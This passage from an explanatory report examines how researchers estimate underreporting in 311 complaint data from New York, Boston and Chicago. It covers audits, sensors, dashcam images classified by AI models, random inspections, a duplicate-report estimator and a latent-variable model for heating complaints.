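The poorest quarter would get 25% of repairs under the complaints rule, 33% under the street-score rule and 38% under the adjusted rule. Kontokosta and Hong present the adjusted rule as the most equitable.

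But the adjustment may largely reproduce the street score. Suppose potholes make up the same share, s, of street complaints in every square. A square with C street complaints then has s × C pothole complaints. Multiplying by expected complaints, E, over actual complaints, C, gives s × C × E/C = s × E. Actual complaints cancel out, leaving a constant multiple of the street score times miles and parcels. In practice, the cancellation is incomplete because the share of potholes varies and the pothole data cover only 2017. Even so, it is unsurprising that the statistical difference between under- and over-reporting squares disappeared after the adjustment.

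A city with up-to-date street scores could use them instead of adjusted complaints. Kontokosta and Hong argue for the adjustment because inspections are slow and costly, while complaints arrive every day. If a city calculates each square's ratio once and applies it to later complaints, a new burst of reports adds information that the old score lacks. Their study didn't test this use, and testing it would require a second round of street scores.

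Actual repairs were also less one-sided than the complaints rule implies. The richest quarter had the fewest potholes filled per mile, at 0.016, compared with 0.022 in the poorest quarter and 0.041 in the third. These values are far below the expected repairs in the same table, about one per mile, so the units must differ and only the order is usable. The median time from complaint to repair was four days in both under-reporting and over-reporting squares.

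### Walking the streets in Boston

Street scores show the general state of a road, but not whether anyone reported a particular hole. For a more specific measure, O'Brien, Sampson and Winship (2015) used street audits in Boston in *Ecometrics in the Age of Big Data*. According to O'Brien's *An Introduction to Urban Informatics*, the audits found 244 broken street lights, and the public works department assessed every sidewalk. The researchers used this data to estimate a "civic response rate", the likelihood that residents of an area would report a broken light or sidewalk.

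There was less than one broken light for every two of Boston's 543 census block groups, the subdivisions of census tracts, which was too few to score each area directly. O'Brien, Sampson and Winship instead looked for signs of responsiveness in the 311 log, such as the number of registered users who had reported problems in public places, and calibrated them against litter that the auditors had recorded. The city could then update the correction from the log without another audit. They found that the corrected measures of disorder were reliable when calculated every two months for census tracts and every six months for block groups.

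A reliable measure in this sense is consistent, but it can still be wrong. In O'Brien's slides, the corrected measure of graffiti and rubbish had a correlation of only 0.21 with the disorder that residents perceived, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation. The correlation was 0.36 for housing problems and other neglect of private property. Residents' perceptions are also subjective, so a perfect match was unlikely, but correlations this low give little reason to treat the corrected log as a substitute for looking at the street.

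The calibration can also go out of date. It used requests from 2010 to 2012, but Boston relaunched its 311 app in August 2015. Requests then rose by 234.5% in the Jamaica Plain neighbourhood and 82.3% citywide, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems*. After such a change, the same number of active users may indicate a different reporting rate, and measuring that rate would require a new audit.

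New audits are rare because they are expensive. *How to Navigate the Data Deluge*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), reports that no city has completed more than two full assessments in a decade. In 2014 and 2015, Boston city staff logged 5,695 cases, a fifth of them in Dorchester, during an audit planned to cover 850 miles of streets, according to the Dorchester Reporter (2015). They went out both to look for broken infrastructure and to hear residents' concerns. Cases that came from conversations depend on who speaks up, just as 311 complaints do, so an audit meant to measure underreporting should record them separately.

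### Crowds and complaints in New York

Some problems last only an hour, so inspectors cannot check them afterwards. *Measuring sensitivity to social distancing behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kontokosta, Hong and Bonczak, 2022) used mobile phone location data to study one of these. Between 28 March and 4 July 2020, New Yorkers made more than 71,000 complaints to 311 about people standing too close together or not wearing masks. The study compared the number of visits to a shop or café in the six-hour period of a complaint with its usual number when nobody complained. The percentage increase was the threshold for complaining, so if a café normally had four visits and someone complained when it had six, the threshold was 50%.

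Across the city, places were on average 18% busier than usual when people complained about them. For restaurants, cafés and bars, the figure was 23% in Park Slope, a wealthy part of Brooklyn, and 39% in Bensonhurst, a working-class area of the same borough. Complaint counts would therefore have shown less crowding in Bensonhurst than in Park Slope when both were equally busy compared with usual.

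The researchers combined the threshold and the density of visits into a sensitivity score for each zip code. The most sensitive quarter of zip codes had a median income of $89,000 and were 55% non-Hispanic White, compared with $68,000 and 41% in the least sensitive quarter. Income did not rise steadily with sensitivity, since the second-least sensitive quarter had a median income of only $63,000.

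A serious gap in this design is that it covers only buildings with at least one complaint, 7,670 in all, so it leaves out any shop that was packed every day without anyone complaining. Phone counts also measure crowding, not masks or the distance between people. And, as the researchers acknowledge, the data cannot separate people who didn't mind a crowd from people who minded but didn't call. That difference may not matter for deciding where to send inspectors, but it is crucial for choosing a remedy, because a simpler app might help residents who were put off by the phone line but would not help those who saw no problem.

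### Inspecting whether or not anyone complains

A city can also use an independent record, instead of complaints, to find problems. New York already does this for a few services. It rates every street from 1 to 10 about once a year (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025, *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*). It also inspects buildings for rats block by block, in addition to the visits it makes after complaints. City engineers in Boston assess the pavement on every block before the city schedules resurfacing.

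Inspections help measure underreporting only if complaints did not prompt them. New York's rat data do not record why an inspector visited, so Balachandar and colleagues kept only visits where inspectors had checked many other buildings in the same census tract that week. On a map of eight weeks in 2023, the discarded visits were scattered across the city, while the kept visits formed dense blocks. The rule can still misclassify visits, for example when one serious complaint leads inspectors to sweep a whole street. Recording the reason for each visit would remove the guesswork at almost no cost.

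The main resource these programmes need is inspectors' time, which limits how often they inspect and how much they cover. A pothole can open in March and be filled by May without affecting an annual street rating. Rat inspectors working block by block cover only some areas in any two months. Balachandar and colleagues assembled more than a million ratings from 2021 to 2023, but these covered just five types of problem, while their complaint data covered 139. New York has no comparable inspections for most of what residents report. Where ratings exist, researchers can build models that combine them with complaints. In Washington, other researchers found that complaints were a poor predictor of rat inspection results.

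### Flood and heat sensors

Sensors can record conditions continuously, which suits problems that come and go. FloodNet, a partnership between New York City's government and universities, mounts ultrasonic sensors above streets to measure the distance down to the surface, which shrinks as water rises. It had 67 active sensors during the storm of 29 September 2023 and had placed sensors at 253 sites by December 2024 (Franchi, Garg et al., 2025, *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection*). The city has 2,327 census tracts, so 253 sites could reach at most 11% of them.

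The sensors are designed to be cheap, but they need maintenance. *Urban Waterlogging Detection* (2024) describes road sensors in general as difficult to maintain and rarely able to cover a whole city. FloodNet chooses sites by flood risk and with advice from communities, which is sensible for flood warnings. But areas that nobody suspected of flooding are the least likely to have a sensor, so the average reading is not representative of the city's streets.

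A temperature sensor in a flat could do the same for heating. It would record a boiler failure at three in the morning, when a tenant may be asleep or may not think it worth calling. An inspector who arrives two days later may find the radiators hot again. But every flat needs its own sensor, because one side of a building can be warm while the other is cold. A sensor next to a radiator or an open window will also give misleading readings.

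Heat sensors need a tenant's consent, and a tenant who is too afraid of the landlord to call 311 may refuse a sensor for the same reason. If a city puts sensors only in buildings with past heating violations, it will mostly learn about buildings whose tenants already complain, since New York's inspectors usually come after a complaint. To find unreported heating problems, the city would have to offer sensors in randomly chosen buildings and report how many tenants refused.

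### Phones and cameras in cars

A sensor in a moving vehicle can cover far more streets than a fixed one. Boston tried this with Street Bump, an app launched in 2012 that used a phone's motion sensor to record jolts while its owner drove. Drivers didn't have to notice a pothole or decide to report it. But the app could collect data only where people drove with it running, and poorer and older residents were then less likely to own a smartphone. In the data, a broken road that no app users drove on would have looked the same as a smooth one.

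Dashcam coverage also depends on who drives where. Franchi and colleagues obtained 926,212 dashcam images of New York from the day of the September 2023 storm, mostly from drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft. Coverage was good for a single day, with a median of 220 images per census tract and fewer than 50 in only 5.2% of tracts. But drivers go where there are passengers and turn back from deep water, so the worst-flooded streets may be missing.

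The researchers used Cambrian, a 2024 AI model that can answer questions about pictures, to check each image for more than a foot of standing water. This took six high-end graphics cards about a week, or roughly 1,000 card-hours. If a card cost a dollar an hour to rent, that would be about $1,000 per storm, plus the cost of the images. That is too slow for emergency response but fast enough for planning drains.

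Cambrian flagged about 1,850 images as flooded, or 0.2% of the total. To check the model, a researcher looked at 500 random flagged images and 500 random unflagged ones, and found real flooding in 65.8% of the flagged images and 0.6% of the unflagged. Applied to the full set, these rates give about 1,220 flooded images among those flagged and about 5,500 among the other 924,000, which would mean the model missed about four flooded images in five. Because the 0.6% is based on only three images, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 1,100 to 16,000. Even at the low end, the model would have missed about half of the flooded images.

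If Cambrian misses images of flooding equally often everywhere, the misses do little harm to a map. Franchi and colleagues assumed a uniform miss rate when they used a statistical model to correct for Cambrian's errors and share information between neighbouring tracts. The assumption could fail, because *Urban Waterlogging Detection* lists glare, poor light and clear water as difficult conditions for cameras. If one neighbourhood has darker streets than another, its floods may go uncounted.

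With that caution, the results show large gaps in the older sources. About 1 million people, 12% of the city, lived in tracts that the model rated as high-risk. Of these, 433,079 lived in tracts without a flood-related 311 report that day, and 927,908 in tracts with no FloodNet sensor. The tracts of 113,738 people had no 311 report, no sensor and no flooding predicted by the city's stormwater maps. These counts include everyone living in the tracts, whether or not their street flooded. At the same estimated risk, a tract was more likely to have a 311 report if it had higher incomes, more White or Asian residents and fewer Hispanic residents.

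Newer models can do much better on test images, but high test accuracy can still mean many false alarms on a city's streets, where almost every image is dry. In *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026), LLaMA 3.2 identified flood images with 79.96% accuracy before extra training and 99.73% after it. Labeling every image "flooded" would have scored about 72%, because flooded images outnumbered dry ones by 2.6 to 1 in that collection. If the trained model kept the same error rate on a million dashcam images, 2,000 of them flooded, it would find nearly all 2,000 but also raise about 2,700 false alarms.

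Cameras can detect road damage as well as floods. In Jamaica Plain, Data-Smart City Solutions compared 311 reports with 4,856 pavement defects that the company Cyvl had detected with vehicle-mounted laser scanners and cameras. Only 7.9% of 1,000 sampled reports had a detected defect within 50 metres. This figure is not a reporting rate, because the reports covered 14 years and the scan was a snapshot. A pothole reported in 2016 would have been filled long before the scan. Also, 64% of the defects were cracks, which residents seldom report.

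The overlap is also suspiciously small. Jamaica Plain covers about 4.5 square miles, so if the defects were spread evenly, a random point would have about three defects within 50 metres. Either the detections came from a small part of the neighbourhood or the matching went wrong. A useful comparison would match detected potholes with reported ones from the same streets and weeks.

### Drawing a small random sample

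A city that can't afford to inspect every street can still inspect a random sample. It uses a random number generator to choose blocks from a full list, then sends inspectors to every chosen block, including those with no complaints. Inspectors need written rules on what counts as a pothole or a littered street, and they shouldn't know how many complaints a block has had. If they replace a block that is hard to inspect with an easier one nearby, the sample is no longer random.

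Inspecting a few hundred random blocks can give a useful estimate of how widespread a common problem is. In *Spatial predictive properties of built environment characteristics*, eleven trained raters examined randomly assigned locations in Google Street View and found garbage at 41.2% of them. If a city's inspectors found litter on the same share of n random blocks, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.412 × 0.588/n), or about 10 percentage points for 100 blocks, 5 for 400 and 2.4 for 1,600. If each visit takes 15 minutes including travel, 400 blocks would take one inspector 100 hours, or two and a half weeks.

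Estimating the reporting probability takes more work, because the estimate's precision depends on how many problems inspectors find rather than how many blocks they visit. Suppose inspectors visit some blocks in neighbourhoods A and B and check whether each pothole they find has ever been reported. The table shows typical results, with 95% ranges from the Wilson method, which suits small counts.

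| Share of blocks visited | A: potholes with a report | A: plausible reporting probability | B: potholes with a report | B: plausible reporting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% | 2 of 6 | 10% to 70% |
| 50% | 10 of 100 | 6% to 17% | 12 of 30 | 25% to 58% |

If the city visits only a tenth of the blocks, the ranges overlap too much for it to tell which neighbourhood reports more, but visiting half the blocks would be enough. A cheaper option is to visit a tenth of the blocks in many neighbourhoods and compare groups of neighbourhoods, such as low-income and high-income ones. The city would learn whether poorer areas report less, but not which area reports the least.

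The true ranges would be somewhat wider, because potholes on the same block tend to be reported or missed together. If one resident reports everything on the street, five reported potholes reflect only that person's behavior. Visiting many blocks briefly is therefore better than examining a few thoroughly. Rare problems need a different approach, because if 2% of blocks have a sewer cave-in, 400 visits will find only about eight.

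A single visit also makes reporting look rarer than it is, because cities fix reported problems sooner. Suppose 100 potholes open each month. Residents report 40 of them immediately and crews fill those after four days, while the other 60 stay open for 30 days. On any given day about 65 potholes are open, and only five of them have been reported. An inspector would conclude that residents report 8% of potholes, when they actually report 40%. To avoid this error, inspectors can return to the same blocks every few days and track each new pothole until someone reports it or a crew fills it. During that time they should keep the potholes they find out of the 311 log, except for dangerous ones, which the city has to fix immediately even if it loses some data.

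## Estimating underreporting from the complaint records alone

New York schedules inspections for only a handful of the problems its residents report. For the rest, analysts have no independent record to compare with the complaint log. Researchers have instead estimated underreporting from details in the log itself, such as how many people reported the same fallen branch, how much time passed between their reports, and which buildings never had a complaint.

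Methods that use only complaint records need assumptions in place of inspections. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg), which models flooding, points out that without added assumptions nobody can tell an unreported event from one that never happened. One method assumes that strangers report a public problem independently and at a steady rate. Another, designed for cold apartments, assumes that a building's age and shape affect its heating but not how readily its tenants complain.

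### How duplicate reports reveal the delay

Suppose a branch falls on a pavement on Monday and nobody reports it until Thursday. The city then knows the branch is there, but not when it fell. From Thursday on, it can count further reports until a crew arrives. If passers-by report the branch at the same steady rate before and after the first call, the city can use these later reports to estimate how long a first report usually takes.

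Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, turned this idea into an estimator. It originates in research on counting species, where repeat sightings help to estimate how many species nobody has seen yet. They treat the reports about one problem as a Poisson process, which means that the chance of a report in the next hour stays the same however many people have already called. The reporting rate, r, is then:

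r = duplicate reports ÷ days observed after the first report

The analyst adds up both quantities over all problems of the same type in the same area. The first report doesn't count towards the total, because every problem in the log has one by definition. Here is an invented example with four potholes:

| Pothole | Days from first report to repair | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
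| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 6 |

Six duplicates over 60 days give a rate of 0.1 reports a day, or an average reporting delay of 10 days. Pothole 3's ten days without a duplicate count too, because they are evidence of slow reporting. Six duplicates are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% range for the delay is about 5 to 27 days.

The number of potholes cancels out, because an area with twice as many would have about twice the duplicates and twice the days, and so the same rate. Liu and colleagues checked this on simulated data with a true rate of 2 reports a day. When they raised the number of new problems from 1 to 5 a day, the estimate stayed between 2.00 and 2.05, while a plain count of reported problems rose from 1.2 to 6.0 a day.

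### Which days to count

The count of reports has to start at the first report or later and end while the problem still exists. The end date may depend on reports that have already arrived but not on reports still to come, so the estimate is still valid if inspectors respond faster to a tree with ten reports.

Counting time only up to the last report makes the estimated reporting rate too high. Pothole 3 would contribute no days, and the other potholes would lose the time between their last report and their repair. In the simulation, this mistake produced an estimate of about 8.6 reports a day instead of 2.

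For street trees in New York, Liu and colleagues stopped counting days at the inspection, the work order or 100 days after the first report, whichever came first. They set the 100-day limit because a community group may clear a branch without telling the city, and counting days after that would make residents look slow to report a branch that was already gone.

Duplicate counts are also misleading if they ignore how long people had to report each problem. The average inspected tree problem had 1.67 reports in Brooklyn and 1.12 in Manhattan. But the median wait for an inspection was 8.7 days in Brooklyn and 2.3 in Manhattan, so people in Brooklyn had much longer to file duplicates.

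*Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites the duplicate method but reverses it. Its system for sorting complaints to New York's buildings department estimates the chance that a resident reports a problem as one minus the share of reports that are duplicates. Suppose Eastside and Westside have ten potholes each. Eastside's residents file 40 reports, including 30 duplicates, and Westside's file 12, including two duplicates. The formula gives Eastside a reporting probability of 25% and Westside 83%, although Eastside's residents report far more.

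Aldridge and colleagues then divide the number of reports by this probability to estimate the number of problems. That would turn Eastside's ten potholes into 160 and Westside's into about 14, so a city using the correction would give even more attention to the people who already complain most. They describe the correction both as a step before training and as the most important extension for future work, so it is unclear whether their published results depend on it.

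### Why the problem has to be public

The method assumes that witnesses decide independently whether to report. People who walk past a pothole mostly don't know each other, so one report tells the analyst little about whether the next passer-by will call. Tenants with bed bugs may influence each other. One may stay silent because a neighbour has already called, and the missing duplicate would make the building look slow to report. Or an organiser may persuade ten of them to call on the same evening, and the extra duplicates would make it look quick.

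Repeat calls from one person cause a similar problem, because six calls about the same branch can make it look as if different people report branches quickly. New York's parks department gave Liu and colleagues scrambled versions of callers' names, phone numbers and email addresses, which let them remove most repeat calls. They also ran a stricter analysis that treated a caller without contact details as a repeat of any earlier anonymous caller, and the estimates barely changed. Analysts who use the public data can't make these checks, because the city removes callers' details.

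Someone also has to link reports about the same problem. The parks department does this only for requests that it inspects, which were 63% of the total. Chicago links duplicates even before an inspection, but its departments often leave them unlabelled. Each missed link counts a duplicate as a separate problem, so residents seem to report problems more slowly than they do. If staff miss more links in some neighbourhoods than in others, comparisons between those neighbourhoods will be wrong.

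### Results for New York's street trees

The New York study used 223,416 requests about street trees from June 2017 to June 2020. After removing uninspected requests, repeat callers and incomplete records, Liu and colleagues had 81,638 separate problems. They estimated the reporting rate with a regression in which the logarithm of the rate is a sum of terms for the type of problem, the tree's size and condition, the inspector's risk score and the location. Because different combinations share these terms, data on common combinations help estimate the rates for rare ones.

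For a hazardous tree of average size in Manhattan, in poor condition and with the top risk score of 12, the sum is:

r = exp(−3.229 + 1.418 + 0.438 + 0.607) = 0.46 reports a day

The four terms are a baseline and additions for a hazard, for Manhattan and for the risk score. One divided by the rate gives an average delay of 2.2 days. In Queens, where the borough term is −0.249, the delay is 4.3 days. The estimated delays are much longer for less urgent problems. They are 16 days in Manhattan and 31 in Queens for illegal tree damage, and 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens for damage involving roots, sewers or pavements. It makes sense that people report a dangerous tree sooner than roots they can hardly see.

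These delays apply only to some trees. Far more problems had no second report than a Poisson process would predict, so the main model assumes that some can never get one. A resident may have asked for pruning that nobody else cares about, or an official may have marked the spot as already reported. The model estimates that 66% of problems are of this kind, so the 2.2-day delay applies only to the other third. The table applies the coefficients from four versions of the model to the same hazardous tree.

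| Version of the model | Delay in Manhattan | Delay in Queens | Queens delay ÷ Manhattan delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, 100-day limit | 2.2 days | 4.3 days | 2.0 |
| Main model, 30-day limit | 1.7 days | 2.9 days | 1.7 |
| Main model, 200-day limit | 2.5 days | 5.2 days | 2.1 |
| No allowance for one-report problems, 100-day limit | 12.0 days | 12.4 days | 1.0 |

Changing the time limit makes little difference, but removing the allowance for one-report problems almost eliminates the gap between the boroughs. In the plain model, which lacks this allowance, 100 days without a second report are strong evidence of slow reporting, while in the main model they mostly suggest that the tree would never have received a second report.

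Liu and colleagues prefer the main model because it better matches the large number of trees without duplicates. But it is no better than the plain model at predicting how many duplicates a particular tree will get. The correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.12 for the main model and 0.13 for the plain one. The two models give similar results for the types of problem but not for Manhattan and Queens, although Liu and colleagues describe the results as similar. Their estimate that some neighbourhoods report three times as fast as others also comes from a model with the allowance. It is safe to conclude that residents report hazards much faster than root damage, but the size of the gap between boroughs is uncertain.

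The associations with residents' characteristics are small. Reporting rates were about 6% higher where the share of white residents was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between neighbourhoods. The same increase in income per head went with a rate 5% higher, and in the share of college graduates, 4% higher. For the share of Black residents, the rate was 4% lower. Each figure comes from a separate regression that included one of these characteristics and the details of the tree.

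When Liu and colleagues put several characteristics into one regression, the associations with income and white residents remained, but the association with college graduates turned negative. It became indistinguishable from zero once they added population density. So there is little evidence that education matters separately from income, race and density.

These estimates also differ from what a simpler measure, the number of reported problems per street tree, would suggest. Neighbourhoods with more reported problems per tree had, if anything, slightly lower estimated reporting rates.

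### Checking the estimates against storms

Storms provide a rare test of the model because they damage many trees at a known time. Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York around midday on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day, up from about 200 on a normal day. Liu and colleagues took the problems reported over the next ten days, measured the time from noon on 4 August to the first report of each, and compared these delays with the model's predictions.

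They sorted the problems into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual problems the correlation was only 0.20, and after Tropical Storm Ida in 2021 it was 0.13. Low correlations for individual problems are expected even if the model has the rate exactly right, because a tree with an average delay of four days might get its first report within an hour or after two weeks. Averaging over a group removes most of this random variation.

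The 0.88 correlation is good evidence that the model can rank groups of problems by delay, but weaker evidence that it can rank neighbourhoods. In the main model, reporting rates differ about twentyfold between the fastest and slowest types of problem, but only 2.3-fold between boroughs, so differences between types could produce much of the correlation. A better test of the neighbourhood estimates would compare the same type of storm damage across boroughs.

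The storm test also leaves out trees that nobody reported, a limitation of the whole method. Suppose an area has 100 potholes on a busy road, each attracting 0.2 reports a day, and 100 on quiet back streets, each attracting 0.002. All go unrepaired for 30 days. Residents will report almost every pothole on the busy road but only about six on the back streets. Because the busy road supplies nearly all the duplicates and most of the observed days, the estimated delay will be about five days, even though 47% of the area's potholes never get a report. An analyst can reduce this error by estimating busy and quiet streets separately, but only if the data identify which streets are busy.

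### Where Chicago differs

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 949,352 Chicago requests from March 2019 to July 2022, covering potholes, street lights, hydrants, sewers and similar problems. The table shows how the reporting rate changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each characteristic, taken one at a time.

| Neighbourhood characteristic | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | +8% | +7% |
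| White residents | +6% | 0% |
| Black residents | −4% | −2% |
| Hispanic residents | +3% | +7% |
| College graduates | +4% | −5% |
| Income per head | +5% | −5% |

Liu and colleagues call the Chicago results largely consistent with New York's, and they are consistent for urgency, since people reported open fire hydrants fastest, and for density and the share of Black residents. But richer and better-educated areas reported faster in New York and slower in Chicago. The study doesn't explain why, though the two datasets cover different problems, and Chicago's unlabelled duplicates could have affected the estimates. Whatever the reason, a city shouldn't use New York's income pattern to correct its own data.

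### Heating faults that nobody reports

The duplicate method doesn't suit heating complaints from apartment buildings, because tenants in the same building can agree on who will call. But heating complaints make up too much of New York's log to ignore. The news site City Limits found that tenants made 250,000 complaints about a lack of heat in the year to June 2025, not counting those about hot water.

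Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, analysed 1,636,248 records of heating and hot water complaints from October 2010 to May 2018. They covered buildings with two or more flats during the heating season, from October to May, when landlords must provide heat. They distinguished two forms of underreporting. "Nonreporting" means a building had a fault during the season but none of its tenants called. "Less-than-expected" reporting means at least one tenant called, but there were fewer calls than from similar buildings with outages of similar length.

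Boxer and colleagues had to estimate nonreporting from positive-unlabelled data. They assume that a call proves there was a fault, but a building with no calls may have been warm, or it may have been cold and nobody called. Whether such a building was cold is a latent variable, one the model infers because nobody observed it.

The model has two equations. One uses building features, such as age, depth, basement and boiler, to predict whether the building had a fault. The other uses neighbourhood features, such as rents, languages and the share of older residents, to predict whether someone in a given flat would call about a fault.

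With every neighbourhood feature at its average, the estimated chance that a flat calls about a fault during the season is p = 7.7%. The chance that it stays silent is 1 − p, or 92.3%. If the flats decide independently, all u flats in the building stay silent with probability (1 − p)^u. The chance that at least one calls is therefore:

chance that the building reports = 1 − (1 − p)^u

The chance that a fault is reported is 1 − 0.923⁴, or 27%, in a building with 4 flats, and 98% in one with 50. So even when tenants are equally willing to call, most faults in small buildings go unreported, while nearly all in large buildings are reported.

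A lack of complaints is also stronger evidence that a building is warm when the building is large. A building with average features has an estimated 18% chance of a fault in a season. If no one complains, that chance falls only to 14% for a building with 4 flats, but to 0.4% for one with 50.

The researchers didn't know any of the coefficients in advance, so they fitted the model by expectation-maximisation. This procedure starts with rough coefficients and uses them to estimate how likely each silent building is to have had a fault. It then refits both equations using these probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the results stop improving. Boxer and colleagues also tested the procedure on partly artificial data with known coefficients, which can check the fitting but not whether the assumptions are true of New York.

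### What the heating model assumes

The most important assumption is that neighbourhood features affect calls but not faults. Suppose two areas have buildings of the same age and design. In the low-rent area, 40% of buildings have a fault each season, while better maintenance keeps this to 20% in the high-rent area. Tenants report half of the faults in both areas, so calls come from 20% of buildings in the low-rent area and 10% in the high-rent area.

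The model's equation for faults leaves out rent, so it can't account for the better maintenance in the high-rent area. It might give both areas the same 30% chance of a fault. Matching the calls would then require a reporting probability of 67% in the low-rent area and 33% in the high-rent area, even though tenants in both are equally willing to report.

The formula for u flats also assumes that a fault affects the whole building. In one Flatbush building, a broken radiator kept a tenant's bedroom below the legal temperature after the heat had come back on, according to City Limits' *How NYC Closed Tens of Thousands of No Heat Complaints*. Only that tenant had a reason to call, so the chance of a report was p, however many flats the building had. The records don't consistently show which flat has the problem, so Boxer and colleagues couldn't separate these cases from boiler failures.

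The estimates also require assuming that every complaint came from a real fault. Some calls may have been mistaken or about an interruption that the landlord quickly fixed. If such calls are more common in some areas, the map of estimated faults will be wrong there.

### Counting calls per flat per day

Large buildings almost always produce at least one call in a season, so nonreporting says little about them. For buildings with at least one call, Boxer and colleagues calculated:

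calls per flat per day = calls ÷ (flats × days of outage)

If residents of a 20-flat building make 12 calls during a six-day outage, the rate is 12 ÷ (20 × 6), or 0.1 calls per flat per day. The average for all buildings was 0.055.

This figure includes the first call, which every building in the analysis must have, so it isn't a reporting rate like the one for trees. One call during a one-day outage in a two-flat building gives 0.5, while one call during a ten-day outage in a 64-flat building gives 0.0016. Boxer and colleagues therefore compared each building only with others of similar size and outage length in the same season, such as buildings with four to seven flats and eight to 15 days of outage. They ranked the buildings within each group and looked for neighbourhoods with unusually many low-ranked buildings.

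The length of an outage is also an estimate, measured from the first call to the date the city closed the complaints. If tenants wait a week before anyone calls, the estimate leaves out that week, so a slow first call doesn't lower the building's rank.

A closing date is also poor evidence of a repair. City Limits found that the city had closed tens of thousands of heat complaints without an inspection. Boxer and colleagues partly allowed for unsolved problems by counting calls within two days of closure as part of the same outage if inspectors couldn't get in or had found a violation. But if the city closes complaints early and tenants stop calling, the outage will look too short and the calls per day too high.

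### Black neighbourhoods and high-rent neighbourhoods

Areas with more Black residents had a higher estimated chance of reporting a heating fault, and areas with higher rents had a lower one. These results contradict the idea that disadvantaged neighbourhoods always report less. The table gives the estimates for an increase of one standard deviation in each feature. The ranking runs from 0 to 100, and a lower rank means fewer calls relative to similar buildings.

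| Neighbourhood feature | Chance that a flat calls about a fault (average 7.7%) | Change in the building's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 10.5% | +1.5 |
| Spanish-speaking households with limited English | 8.6% | −0.5 |
| Median rent | 7.2% | −0.6 |
| Households with limited English that speak Asian languages | 7.2% | −0.4 |
| Residents aged 70 or over | 7.1% | −0.8 |
| Households with children | 6.7% | −0.5 |
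| Residents who vote | 6.6% | 0.0 |

Boxer and colleagues think expensive buildings may have the age and design associated with heating faults, but also managers who fix the faults quickly. Tenants may also have other ways to get the heat back on. The example of the two areas with equal reporting has the same problem, so the result for rent is weak evidence that richer tenants are reluctant to call.

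For Black neighbourhoods, they point to larger buildings, lower rents and more frequent, possibly more serious, faults. They don't conclude that Black residents are more willing to report. Building size can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking compares buildings of similar size and still shows more calls in these areas, though the difference is small, at 1.5 places out of 100. But the ranking doesn't measure how cold the flats were, and ten days without any heat will probably produce more calls than ten days of lukewarm radiators.

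The two measures give conflicting results for Spanish-speaking households with limited English. Areas with more of these households had less estimated nonreporting, but their buildings made fewer calls than similar buildings elsewhere. Boxer and colleagues suggest that these households often live in buildings with more than ten flats, where someone nearly always calls. The formula for u flats should already allow for this. The explanation would be more convincing if large buildings also had more faults than the model predicts, which is possible because the equation for faults leaves out the number of flats. Boxer and colleagues consider the second measure, the ranking, more useful for deciding where to encourage reporting, and it suggests that limited English reduces calls.

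Older residents reported less on both measures. One Staten Island neighbourhood had only three apartment buildings, all reserved for elderly people, with 265 flats in total. The residents made 12 heating calls in eight seasons. The model estimated more unreported faults there than in the surrounding area. That is plausible, but the boilers may have been reliable, and a few winter visits would help to check.

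### Why an earlier heating study found the opposite

In 2017, Kontokosta and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 study, examined the same type of complaint in New York. They found that areas with more minority residents and more people with limited English underreported heating problems, while areas with high rents and incomes overreported them.

They trained a model to predict which buildings would have a heating violation (a breach of the housing code recorded by the city) and compared its predictions with complaints in the 2016–17 season. They classified 19,317 buildings with a predicted violation but no complaint as under-reporting, and 7,498 with a complaint but no predicted violation as over-reporting.

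Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two models handled wealth. The 2017 model used property value to predict violations. If it predicted more violations in low-value buildings, those without complaints would tend to count as under-reporting, and high-value buildings with complaints would tend to count as over-reporting. The 2025 model left property value out of the equation for faults and put rent in the equation for calls, so any link between wealth and better heating would appear as a difference in reporting. Each model relied on an assumption about where wealth belonged, and the complaint records couldn't show which assumption was right.

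The 2017 method also had a weaker standard of comparison. It predicted a violation in 24% of buildings, although the city had issued violations to only 5% during the three years of training data. Some of the extra predictions may have correctly identified faults that nobody reported, but many were probably false alarms. The violations used for training also came largely from buildings whose tenants had complained, because inspections mostly follow complaints.

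The 2025 study is better designed because it accounts for the number of flats and adds a comparison of buildings with similar outages. This is a reason to doubt the 2017 pattern, but not to conclude that Black neighbourhoods report more as a rule. Boxer and colleagues warn policymakers not to apply their findings to other cities or to problems other than heating and hot water. Their data also describe neighbourhoods, so they can't be used to tell which tenants in a building called.

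### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on whether unrelated people can see the problem, and then on what the city recorded. Before relying on the duplicate method, an analyst should check a sample of linked reports by hand and run the model with and without an allowance for problems reported only once. Before relying on the heating model, the analyst should try moving features such as rent from one equation to the other. If the ranking of neighbourhoods changes, the assumptions are determining the result.

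Even a few scheduled inspections can help show which version is closer to the truth, and a model can combine them with complaints, as Balachandar and colleagues did. They caution that inspection ratings may still be biased, even after removing visits prompted by complaints.

| Problem and available data | Suitable method | What it estimates | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public problem, with linked duplicates and inspection or repair dates | Duplicates per day after the first report | Reporting rate and average delay | Repeat callers, missed links and problems that almost nobody reports |
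| Public problem, with unlinked reports | Match reports by place, time and type, then count duplicates per day | The same, less reliably | Merging two problems or splitting one |
| Problem inside a building, with building features and the number of flats | Latent-variable model | Chance that a silent building had a fault | Good maintenance that looks like reluctance to call |
| Problem inside a building, with several calls and closing dates | Calls per flat per day, compared among similar buildings | Which areas make fewer calls than expected | Wrong outage lengths and differences in severity |
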